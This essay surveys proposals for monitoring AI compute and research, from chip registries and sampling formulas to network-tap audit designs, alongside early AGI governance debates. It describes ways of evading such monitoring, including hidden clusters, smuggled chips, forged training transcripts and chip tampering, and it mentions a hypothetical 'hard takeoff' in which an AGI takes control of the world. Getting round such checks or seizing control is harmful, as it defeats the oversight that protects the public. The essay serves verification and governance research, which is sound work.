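# Can AI Computing and Research Be Monitored? Scale, Capture and Evasion

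## What compute monitoring is meant to do

Compute monitoring is the attempt by a government, or by a body that several governments set up, to track the processors that companies and states use to build and run artificial intelligence. In this field, "compute" means both processing power and an amount of processing. The basic question is whether an authority could know who is running large AI computations, and where.

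Several proposals for governing AI now depend on whether computing can be monitored. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause their most advanced AI work while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses it as the test case for a model of such pacts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a milder measure, in which AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on advanced AI development can be verified and independently audited. Technical opinion is less settled. One approach would build the checks into the hardware,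 and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for making that work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI model learns from data by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step. Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both normally take place on AI chips, which are processors built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one computation. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

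Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a real training run gets 30 per cent of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 2,100 years to repeat the training, and a cluster of 10,000 would need about eleven weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that such a cluster would draw around 10 megawatts throughout.

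Inference with one copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and Sastry and colleagues think it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running such a copy. Most monitoring proposals therefore focus on training and mass deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months and largely excludes smaller uses.

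### Why watch the chips

The case for controlling AI through compute starts with the large amount that advanced models need. The compute used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Sastry and colleagues add that four properties make compute unusually easy to govern. It is detectable, because a large cluster sits in an industrial building with heavy cooling and a power connection that required approval. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is narrow. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips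 need.

The other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) are harder to control. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can share it at almost no cost and still have it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Researchers are visible enough, but there is no good measure of what a given researcher could build, and a free society limits how closely officials may watch them. Sastry and colleagues rate all four inputs on the four properties, and compute scores high on every one, while the others never score above medium. Data and algorithms do badly on detectability, and talent does worst on quantifiability.

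These are judgements rather than measurements, and the authors concede that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses especially large amounts of compute, biases the analysis towards compute. Still, chips take up far more physical space than software. For similar reasons, Baker and colleagues prefer to count compute rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which fit on a disk.

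The case for monitoring compute rests on facts that can change. Every year, better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability and better chips lower the price of each FLOP. New methods may also let developers spread one training run over many small sites. Some risky work already needs little compute. For example, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models should still come from the few actors with the most compute. That is a fair answer for an authority that wants to monitor the most advanced models, but it doesn't help one that wants to keep a particular ability from everyone permanently, which Baker and colleagues think is probably unworkable.

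### Four tasks that come apart

An authority might want to know where the chips are, who controls them, what they are computing, and what researchers have discovered. It could learn one of these things without learning the others.

Knowing who owns an AI chip does not establish where it is or who uses it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced more than three quarters of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent (it was looking for large sites). Most people who want AI chips rent them from a cloud company, so even a completely accurate chip registry, meaning a record of who holds each chip and where, could list the cloud company instead of the user.

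Determining what the chips compute is harder still. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use, and most data centres run ordinary workloads alongside AI ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one way to check. Inspectors record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches the record. The method covers only clusters that the inspectors already know about, so undeclared compute is "fully outside" its scope.

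That gap matters because violators can choose where to break the rules. Suppose inspectors would catch 99 per cent of violations at declared sites, those the owner has reported, but only 20 per cent of secret projects elsewhere. A sensible violator would avoid the declared sites, so the system's real detection rate would be close to 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore judge any scheme to be about as strong as its weakest part.

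Discoveries may leave no trace in the hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as earlier research. An idea like that changes what every existing cluster can do without any change to the hardware. Monitoring people instead is also difficult because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can give a credible account of what one team is doing but can hardly show that no other team exists.

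### Scale, capture and evasion

Monitoring can fail because there is too much to watch. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous oversight. Lowering the compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, adds to the burden because it brings in smaller sites, which are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks odd on a building its size, while a site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

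Whoever does the monitoring may also be a problem. An agency can lack staff, money or legal powers, or it can suffer regulatory capture, in which the firms it regulates steer it away from its public purpose. Sastry and colleagues expect powerful actors, including corporations, to attempt such capture as governments gain control over compute. They also warn against letting cloud companies decide who gets access, because those companies earn money by granting it. The technical literature offers little help here. Baker and colleagues set aside the question of who should run the system they analyse, as do Koopmanschap and Barten.

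Monitoring also has to deal with evasion, in which the monitored party tries to avoid detection or get around the rules. Buyers smuggle chips, use chip models that the rules do not cover, or rent capacity in another country. Scale would make monitoring difficult even if every firm were honest, and evasion makes the scale problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable when nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when somebody is.

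### How reliable is reliable enough?

Harack and colleagues write that "no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable." States have accepted very different amounts of doubt. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. How much verification is enough depends on how much harm one missed violation could do.

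The least demanding aim is to catch some violators. Tip-offs and occasional inspections can do this, and that may be enough if each breach does limited damage. Deterring most would-be violators is harder, but perhaps not as hard as one would guess. In Gan's illustrative model, two countries agree to pause. Each values the pause at 2.5, an undetected secret advance at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, an open race follows. With a chance *p* of timely detection, the average value of cheating is 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32, so a one-in-three chance of timely detection removes the incentive to cheat.

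Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring by Gan's formula, far more than either country in the example would pay for. With the most monitoring they would pay for, a secret advance at the start of the pause still succeeds about half the time. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the percentages are not estimates for real governments. The useful result is that ruling out even one secret project takes much more monitoring than deterring cheating, which matters most to anyone who thinks a single hidden project could be catastrophic.

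A monitoring body also has to decide how small a violation it must be able to detect and how many false alarms it can tolerate. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a design for detecting nuclear warheads in orbit, specifies a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which still leaves up to about ten suspects to examine more closely. For AI, there is no agreed smallest violation that monitoring must detect. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that imperfect methods can together form an effective regime, which is plausible if the aim is deterrence. If the aim is exclusion, success depends almost entirely on the size of the smallest project that matters. The 10,000-chip site that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out could repeat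 GPT-4's training run in eleven weeks. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, but with newer algorithms the same amount of compute would now produce a better model than GPT-4.

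## Early arguments, before large AI clusters existed

People were arguing about how to police AI research long before anyone trained a model on thousands of chips. Their concern was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term from the 1990s for software that performs at or above the human level across many kinds of task instead of only one, such as chess. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, published a much-discussed essay in *Wired* magazine about his fear that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would one day copy themselves beyond human control. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity would stop pursuing the knowledge that leads to them, and suggested that scientists and engineers take a kind of Hippocratic oath to that effect.

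With an oath, nobody checks whether people keep it. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called Joy's plan unworkable and "ethically appalling", and predicted that it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. Over the next fifteen years, anyone who wanted oversight of AI research had to answer both objections.

### Boards, agencies and a treaty

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals of the period. The mildest extended existing arrangements. Universities send medical and social research to review boards, and Yampolskiy had proposed similar boards for AI. If a board judged a project to be AGI research, it could supervise the work, limit its funding, or ban part or all of it. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review projects in any dangerous field and forbid those that posed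 an undue risk to human survival, though for AI he thought gathering information was enough for the time being. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs value people's long-term well-being, but gave little detail on how it would work.

A review board sees only what researchers submit to it. That works in universities because they control the money and the premises, but it works less well elsewhere. The United States had already run into this problem in biology. In 2004 it set up an advisory board on research that terrorists could misuse, but the resulting measures covered only federally funded facilities. A similar board for AI would have missed a privately funded project unless somebody went looking for it.

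In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) called for international agencies with powers of surveillance and verification, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, had argued since 2001 that governments should regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, through state agencies and global cooperation. His closest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees civil nuclear power and investigates states that may be using it as cover for weapons. He acknowledged that the model had not worked well. The United States and Russia never accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites, and neither gave inspectors unrestricted access to its biodefence laboratories.

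Hughes thought that AI would need more invasive monitoring than nuclear power. He argued that dangerous biology might take place in a very small laboratory, but that for AI the idea of a "facility" to inspect was "completely irrelevant", so surveillance would have to run through the world's computer networks. He suggested that the groups that already track computer viruses could work with police and military agencies to watch for self-willed software, but he did not explain what they should look for.

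His essay also describes a scheme from biology that looks much more like current proposals for AI chips. The Harvard biologist George Church had suggested that every DNA synthesiser should carry an electronic locator, that makers should sell the machines only to approved laboratories, and that an international authority should register each one. Applied to AI chips, the scheme would be a chip registry with location verification. Hughes did not extend it to AI, and in 2007 there was no obvious piece of equipment on which AI research depended.

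The most detailed treaty design came from Wilson's 2013 paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, which proposed a single agreement for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson wanted every state to join because researchers can move. When the United States considered a ban on human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his cloning in Mexico or Japan. Under the treaty, a body of experts would decide whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If so, all member states would have to regulate the work or even prohibit it until further research was done, and the developers could be required to rebut the finding before they continued.

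For risks whose probability nobody can estimate, the experts could prescribe precautions against the worst case if the cost was modest. Wilson's example was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. He also wanted rules for individual scientists, safeguards for laboratories and oversight of scientific publications. Governments would learn from the experts which research to restrict, but they would still have to find the people doing it. Laboratory safeguards are less suited to software than to biology, which Wilson considered the only immediate danger of the three.

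Hughes and Wilson also saw that overseers might not be independent of the people they oversee. Hughes pointed to the Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations body for food standards, which critics accused of consulting company representatives far more than public health advocates. He wanted the public to keep constant pressure on any new agency to prevent its "weakening and cooptation". Wilson's example was the legal fight over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Opponents had gone to court to stop it, arguing that it might cause a catastrophe, and much of the expert evidence on its safety came from CERN's own scientists. An AI review board would face the same difficulty, since the people best able to judge a project often want such projects to go ahead.

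### Funding instead of regulation

The legal scholar McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that seeking a workable ban was a waste of time. International institutions could not verify that states had stopped building nuclear bombs, he said, even though building one takes a large infrastructure and resources that few groups other than states have. A ban on AI would be much harder to verify, because there were many routes to AI, more were likely to appear, and the research "can be done in a garage" or at an institution no richer than a college. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Even scientists who sincerely wanted to comply would have trouble, because nobody can predict which discoveries will move AI forward.

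He also argued that governments would not let their scientists keep Joy's oath, because computing had become central to military power, and that if one country gave up AI on its own, hostile states would have more incentive to develop it.

McGinnis preferred that the US government fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. He did not think officials knew enough to write rules for such a system, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposed grants modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the US medical-research funder. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

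The great advantage of such a programme is that it needs no inspectors and nobody has to know how many other projects exist. But it does nothing directly about a dangerous project that never applies for a grant. McGinnis's answer was that friendly AI, if it kept a head start in computing power, could help find ways to contain other kinds of AI. Safety would then depend on the funded projects staying ahead of an unknown number of others.

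The garage scenario was an assumption. Three years earlier, Hughes had observed that most technological innovation in the twentieth century came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories, but he too made an exception for AI when he discussed surveillance. Both men wrote when researchers could still produce leading AI work with a good idea and a modest computer.

### Limiting the hardware

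Berglas (2008) did look for the physical bottleneck, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, which he revised until 2012. He agreed with the sceptics about software, writing that once the science was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job. He supported this with a rough calculation from genetics. The human genome would fit on a compact disc of about 700 megabytes. He guessed that 1.5 per cent of it codes for genes, that a tenth of that part concerns intelligence, and that humans and chimpanzees differ in about one per cent of that tenth. That leaves around 0.01 megabytes to explain the difference in intelligence between apes and people, so very few insights might be enough to solve the problem.

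Chips can't be made in a garage, because making them takes ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery, large investments and big teams with many specialties. Berglas therefore proposed making it illegal to build faster computers, which would "starve" any AI of processing power. He compared this to controlling nuclear fuel. A bomb is relatively easy to make once one has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the difficulty of making the fuel protects everyone.

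By his own figures, a ban on faster chips might come too late. Desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task that he reckoned takes up well over 0.01 per cent of the brain. By that measure, a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match a whole brain, and he thought engineers could soon build one. Ideally, he wrote, the world would also reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones, going back to roughly the desktop computer of 1990, which ran at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory. He thought this was enough for nearly everything people used computers for, except games with elaborate graphics.

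It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to this. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that Berglas later told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI, but they don't give his reasons.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made a narrower case in 2012. He argued that the steady growth in chip power depended on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which regulators could easily target and nobody could build in secret. Unlike the ban Berglas wanted, regulating factories would not require people to give up the computers they already had. Branwen's argument has held up better than most claims from the period, since the case for monitoring compute today rests on the same narrow supply chain.

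### Why an AI treaty would be harder to check than a nuclear one

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, argued that controlling AI differs in important ways from controlling nuclear weapons, whose spread sceptics of regulation often cited as proof that arms control fails. His subject was the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical period in which AI systems design their own successors and technological progress speeds up enormously. He developed the comparison further with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and they found some differences that favour a treaty and others that count against it.

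Shulman and Armstrong thought states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to countries that have a deterrent or a protector, but an intelligence explosion in one country would endanger all of them, either through an accident or because the leading state could disarm its rivals. A lead of a few months might be decisive if progress became fast enough.

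An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can recognise. Shulman and Armstrong described AI research as needing only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member state, which Shulman and Armstrong called "incredibly intrusive".

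Enforcing an AI agreement would also be harder than enforcing a nuclear one. Other states can punish a state after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore punishment. The others would therefore have to discover the project in time to stop it.

Shulman also suggested that early AI systems could help by sifting the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of forbidden research. In other work he imagined machine inspectors that would have unlimited access to a country's secrets but could report only treaty violations. A government might accept such an inspector where it would refuse a foreign official, but both sides would first have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the machine.

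### What the 2015 survey concluded

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered mass surveillance ethically problematic and politically unlikely if AGI were the only reason for it. They did not settle how much of it a regulator would need. Several authors had argued that a secret AGI project would be far easier to run than a secret nuclear one. The economist James Miller drew the bleakest conclusion from this, that most nations would break a treaty because they could do so unnoticed. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge technology research tends to need major investments, which a less elaborate form of surveillance might detect. This brief reply turned out to be one of the survey's more important points.

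Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought it would be hard to decide what to look for. Ben Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher, and a co-author argued that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary AI and that attempts to draw one had failed. Compute thresholds avoid this problem by counting arithmetic operations, but the count is only a proxy for danger. Regulation would face obstacles besides detection, since interest groups would lobby over the rules and developers who thought the fears overblown might obey only the letter of the law. Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation, mainly because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which kind of regulation would work best.

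Sotala and Yampolskiy were much more critical of outright bans. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had cited historical examples of societies giving up a technology, including China, which abandoned seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. The two replied that neither change was permanent, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did give up the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, but both had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. Hughes had added that an outlawed technology moves abroad. He also rejected the ban on biological weapons as a precedent, because no country gave up peaceful biology, and in AI no clear line separates safe research from dangerous research.

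The survey groups hardware limits with bans and rejects them all. It argues that no society has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and it finds no theoretical reason to expect success in future. This is a fair reply to Berglas, who would have taken useful computers away from everyone, but it does not answer Branwen's point about a few conspicuous factories, which is a theoretical reason why hardware limits might be enforceable.

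### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The case against monitoring in these years comes down to four claims:

1. Ordinary computers are powerful enough to create a dangerous AI.
2. A few programmers are enough to write it.
3. Such computers and programmers are everywhere.
4. One project that escapes notice is enough for a catastrophe.

If all four are true, a monitoring body would have to watch almost every programmer and computer in the world without a lapse, and no government could do that. The argument combines claims from different writers. McGinnis contributed the idea that AI could be built in a garage, but thought the danger manageable. Berglas believed that a small team could build it and that the result would be catastrophic, but saw that controlling computers might be a way to prevent it.

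Large training runs most weakened the claim about ordinary computers. Its supporters had mostly asked how fast a computer must be to match a working brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and compare them with the supercomputers of November 2012, the fastest of which ran at about 10¹⁶ and the five-hundredth fastest at about 10¹³. (The units for brains and computers do not convert exactly.) By those figures the hardware was nearly fast enough, and their survey discusses a "hardware overhang", in which cheap computers are already available when the missing software is developed.

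Training a model has turned out to take far more computation than running one. The fastest supercomputer of 2012, at full speed, would have needed about 60 years for GPT-4's training run, and the five-hundredth fastest about 60,000 years. A desktop of the kind Berglas described, at several billion operations a second, would have needed roughly a hundred million years. The most capable models therefore cannot currently be trained in a garage, though a method that needs less computation may be possible. The brain suggests that one exists, and the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

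The claim that the ingredients are everywhere has also become weaker. Programmers and laptops are still widespread, but few organizations own a cluster big enough for a large training run. More can rent one, though. The survey already noted in 2015 that Amazon and Google rented out vast amounts of computing power by the hour, so a small group with enough money doesn't have to build its own cluster.

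That is also why the "few programmers" claim is still partly true. A small team now needs access to a cluster, which a monitor could find, but large training runs have not increased the number of people who must have the crucial idea. These runs matter even less once a model exists because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy observed, an AGI that was expensive to develop could still be cheap to copy. A thief who copies a trained model gets the result of the training run without needing the cluster that produced it.

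The claim that one failure is enough depends on how quickly a successful project would gain power, not on the size of computers, so the arrival of large clusters has made it neither stronger nor weaker. In what the survey calls a "hard takeoff", an AGI effectively takes control of the world within a few years or less. In a "soft takeoff", it also becomes far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for them to keep intervening. The economist Robin Hanson expected very rapid growth but still saw it mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, inspectors who find a hidden project a year late can still intervene, but in a hard takeoff that delay could be too long.

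## How proposed monitoring systems would work

The early writers disagreed about whether anyone could find a dangerous AI project at all. Most designs since 2023 start with chips that inspectors already know about, and the problem is how the owner could prove what those chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, laid the groundwork with a plan for checking large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

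A lawful training run and a forbidden one can look identical from outside, because they use the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Uranium enrichment has the same problem, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Shavit assumes that the owner of the chips may want to break the rules, but only if the violation can stay hidden. This assumption helps inspectors a great deal, because an owner who refuses an inspection looks guilty.

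### Evidence from the chip, the owner and the factory

A model in training is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the training process repeatedly adjusts. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in the cluster holds a piece of it. Shavit proposes changing the chips' firmware, their built-in software, so that each chip pauses at random moments and copies the piece it is holding. The moments have to be random, or the owner could prepare for them. The owner stores the copy, and the chip records only a hash, a short code computed from the copy. The hash does not reveal the copy's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.

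A recorded piece of a model doesn't show by itself how the model was trained, so the owner also has to account for it with a transcript of every training run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model at intervals. Repeating a run from the same starting point with the same data gives nearly the same result, and even a crudely rounded piece of a model has far more than 2 to the power of a million possible values. The recorded piece can therefore identify the run that produced it.

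Inspectors test the transcript by repeating short stretches of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. They use a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the owner's data and model stay private. Once they know that a transcript is authentic, they can use the same cluster to check it against the rules. A rule might limit the total FLOP, forbid certain training data, or require approval for models that score too high on a test of dangerous abilities.

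The inspectors visit only a random sample of chips, or have those chips brought to a neutral site. They check that each serial number matches the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. Then they read the recorded hashes and look for physical damage. A skilled attacker with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave marks.

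A fair sample requires a full list of the chips, so the plan includes a chip registry. Shavit proposes that a group of governments start the list at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The registry would record each holder of a chip until it reached its final owner. If the chip went missing before then, the last holder would be responsible.

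### How many chips inspectors must check

Suppose the registry lists *C* chips, *k* of them took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check *s* chips at random. A single check misses the run with probability 1 − *k*/*C*. All *s* checks miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*C*)^*s*, so the chance of catching at least one of the violating chips is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*C*)^*s*

With a registry of one million chips, the formula gives these results:

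| Violating chips (*k*) | Share of registry | Checks for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

About 300 checks are enough to catch a run on 10,000 chips, but catching a run on 100 chips takes about 30,000 checks. The number depends on the violators' share of the registered chips. If the registry grows tenfold, inspectors need ten times as many checks to catch a run of the same size, but no extra checks if the run also grows tenfold. Sampling therefore works best against the largest runs. It gets steadily worse at preventing the development of a particular AI ability, because the number of chips needed for that ability keeps falling.

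Shavit's own calculation also allows for the chance that a chip takes part in a run without recording anything. If a chip makes one recording every ten days on average and works on the run for 30 days, it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. He then assumes that there are ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and that a forbidden run uses 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute used to train GPT-4. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

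This figure is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the size of the run. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, from 2020, among ten million ordinary H100s would take 2.4 million checks a year, or about 2,400 inspectors at the same rate. That rate is an assumption, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, twice the number in the example.

Inspectors may also discover a run too late. If they find it 30 days after it ends, the model already exists and someone may have copied it. Shavit suggests looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit, which requires more checks.

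### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes a complete registry, a truly random choice of chips, and inspections that never miss a violation. If inspectors recognise only half of the violating chips they examine, they can compensate by making about 600 checks instead of 300. But if an owner can predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose, the calculation no longer holds. Several owners might also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and an audit of any one of them would then probably find nothing. To address this, Shavit proposes that an international body sample the whole world's chips as if they had a single owner.

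An incomplete registry is worse, because inspectors never sample an unregistered chip. If all the violating chips are missing from the list, *k* is zero and so is *P*, even if the inspectors check every chip they know about. Shavit acknowledges that the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his proposal needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a run spread over scattered machines is less efficient than one in a single cluster and needs more hardware, so a registry that covers most chips is hard to get around in this way. Older, unregistered chips would still leave a gap while they remain useful.

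Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Controlling known facilities seems manageable to the researchers, partly because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut a building's power if they could not resolve their doubts about it.

Assuming perfect inspection means assuming that inspectors can tell a true transcript from a forged one, which is the hardest open problem in Shavit's plan. Researchers had already defeated earlier methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit's task is harder because the owner knows how the training really went and might spend more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit hopes that inspectors can deter forgers by keeping some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, but he offers no method that provably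 works.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and their firmware has no simple way to tell AI training from anything else. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt a fraction of chips from recording. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored, so the 2023 plan could not, as it stood, establish that a company or country had done no forbidden training.

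### Later designs gather evidence outside the chip

In four later designs, the owner still commits to a record first and inspectors check parts of it afterwards, but these designs rely less on the chip itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, first published its catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The six-layer scheme by Baker and colleagues and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues followed in July 2025. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for MIRI, gives the most specific design of the four.

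| Design | What it checks | What it needs | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Where chips are, whether they do large training runs, whether model tests are genuine | Inspectors inside data centres, or tamper-resistant hardware | Visits now, one add-on device in under two years, most other methods after years of research |
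| Baker and colleagues | Declared and undeclared uses of thousands of chips over months | Chip features, external devices, informants, interviews and intelligence | Staff-based layers with little preparation, technical layers after substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on AI development and use in data centres | Secure chips or network devices, plus a neutral data centre | Within five years of serious effort |
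| Cankaya | Individual pieces of AI work at known sites | Network taps, guarded buildings and an audit room | Aims for installation in weeks or months |

The main reason for monitoring from outside the chip is that a government that suspects a rival is unlikely to trust evidence from that rival's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture in a way that would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. It would also take several years to design a new chip feature and for chips with that feature to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock.

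One compromise is to put a separate security device beside each AI chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", with open designs that any government could examine and enough protection to withstand tampering by a state. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe in the MIRI catalogue, a secure processor sits next to the AI chip, records what is in its memory and controls which other chips it may communicate with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip in response to tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test this add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

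Cankaya proposes monitoring network traffic rather than the chips. Each group of AI servers would communicate with the outside world only through links fitted with a network tap, which sends inspectors hashes of the traffic while the operator keeps the data. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The splitter has no electronics in which to hide anything, so both sides can check it under a microscope.

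Perhaps months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator feeds the data into a sealed audit room inside the same data centre. The room holds at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set repeats the AI work that the operator claims to have done and compares the result with the recorded traffic. If all of them agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, the operator fails the test. If the repeated work gives a different result, or the computers disagree with each other, the parties have to investigate.

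The sampling formula still applies when inspectors sample records instead of chips. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing false reports if one record in a thousand is false, however large the data centre is. The taps are meant to keep the results of a forbidden computation from leaving the building, but they do not stop the computation itself. They work only if guards, cameras and sensors ensure that the results have no other way out.

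Other devices would be less intrusive but would also reveal less. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users' questions but would be too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code.

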